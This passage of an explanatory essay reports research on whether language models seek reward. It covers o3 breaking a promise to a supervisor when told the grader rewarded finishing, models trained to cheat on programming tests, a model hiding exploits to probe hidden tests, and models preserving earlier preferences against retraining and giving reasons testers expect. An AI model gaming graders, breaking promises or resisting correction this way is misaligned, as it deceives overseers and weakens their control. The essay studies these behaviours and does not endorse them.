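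The team tested the method on three models, which it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team blames this on weak training and on the original model, which already favoured the grader. That may be right, but then a single gap can't reliably show whom a model was trained to please. A change in the gap between two versions of one model is better evidence, because any general lean towards the grader in the documents should affect both versions.

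The o3 results are of this kind. The team applied the method to four versions of the model saved at different points in training, using 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the gap grew in favour of the grader against each of the three alternatives. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the team doesn't know why.

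The most worrying experiment tested honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use an editing tool, but the task turned out to require it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

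The late version had already broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it keep its promise, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could finish its work only by reporting false figures.

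Højmark's team also tested two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, before and after Redwood Research trained them in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. Each shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a model before and after this training.

| Model | What the model had to choose | Shift towards the grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in training | Keep a promise or finish the task | 16 |
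| o3, late in training | Keep a promise or finish the task | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Programming style | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | Programming style | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Programming style | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | Programming style | 15 |

The documents said nothing about the tricks these models had learned, so the cheating models seem to have developed a more general interest in the grader. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model had internalized its training less. It also comes from a different company, so documents about OpenAI's graders may have had little relevance to it.

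These findings count against the strong version of Turner's expectation, because reward training did make these models more responsive to what they thought would score well, at least in programming. The findings do not contradict his 2025 prediction, which was about models that also try to influence the reward signal itself, since a preference for the grader's quotation marks falls well short of that.

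### How close this comes to a devaluation test

The invented documents work rather like making a rat ill away from the lever. They give the model new information without letting it practise the task or rewarding it for a new style. A habit of using double quotation marks should persist even after the model learns that a grader dislikes them, so a large gap suggests that the model is predicting the results of its choice.

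But the documents Højmark and colleagues used changed only how to get a high score, and the score itself stayed as attractive a reward as before. This is like telling a rat that its food now comes from a different lever. If the rat switched levers, that would show it had been pressing to get food, but not whether it would keep pressing for a light after the food went bad.

For the same reason, the results can't show whether a model wants high scores for their own sake. The team's definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to get something else, such as protection from being changed. The second is a real possibility, because experiments have shown that a model can act to preserve preferences from its earlier training against later training. In a closer equivalent of devaluation, researchers would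 leave the model believing that the grader prefers double quotation marks, but convince it that nobody uses the grader's scores any more. A model that wanted the scores only as a means to something else should then stop caring about the quotation marks. If it kept using them, the researchers would still have to rule out habit and the possibility that it hadn't believed the scores were no longer used.

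How well such documents change beliefs is uncertain. Jose and Stastny used them in another part of their study, hoping to inoculate a model before its reward training began. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had seen no such documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Documents linking reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, which the model had not connected with it before, had the intended effect. The researchers suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

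A model may therefore profess a belief that it holds only shallowly. A belief too shallow to affect behaviour would produce no gap, so this is less of a problem for the o3 results, where the gaps were large. It matters more when the method finds no gap. Højmark's team had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they admit that on a new model, a gap of 0 could mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that the documents failed. They also studied only one training run of one family of OpenAI models, mostly on short programming tasks, and did not check broadly whether the documents had changed the models in other ways.

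### Reading motives from actions and stated reasons

Some models exploit the system that scores them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

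A model might be interested in the hidden tests because it is trying to get a high score, because it is trying to complete its task and is unsure what counts as completing it, or because it is trying to remain in use.

A model's written reasoning, however long, would not easily settle the matter. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that what a model writes about graders often doesn't correspond clearly to what it then does. Models can also be wrong about whether a grader is present, and a model that suspects a test may give the reasons it expects the testers to like. In one transcript that Højmark's team published, a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader wanted. It chose what users wanted and explained that graders would reward this.
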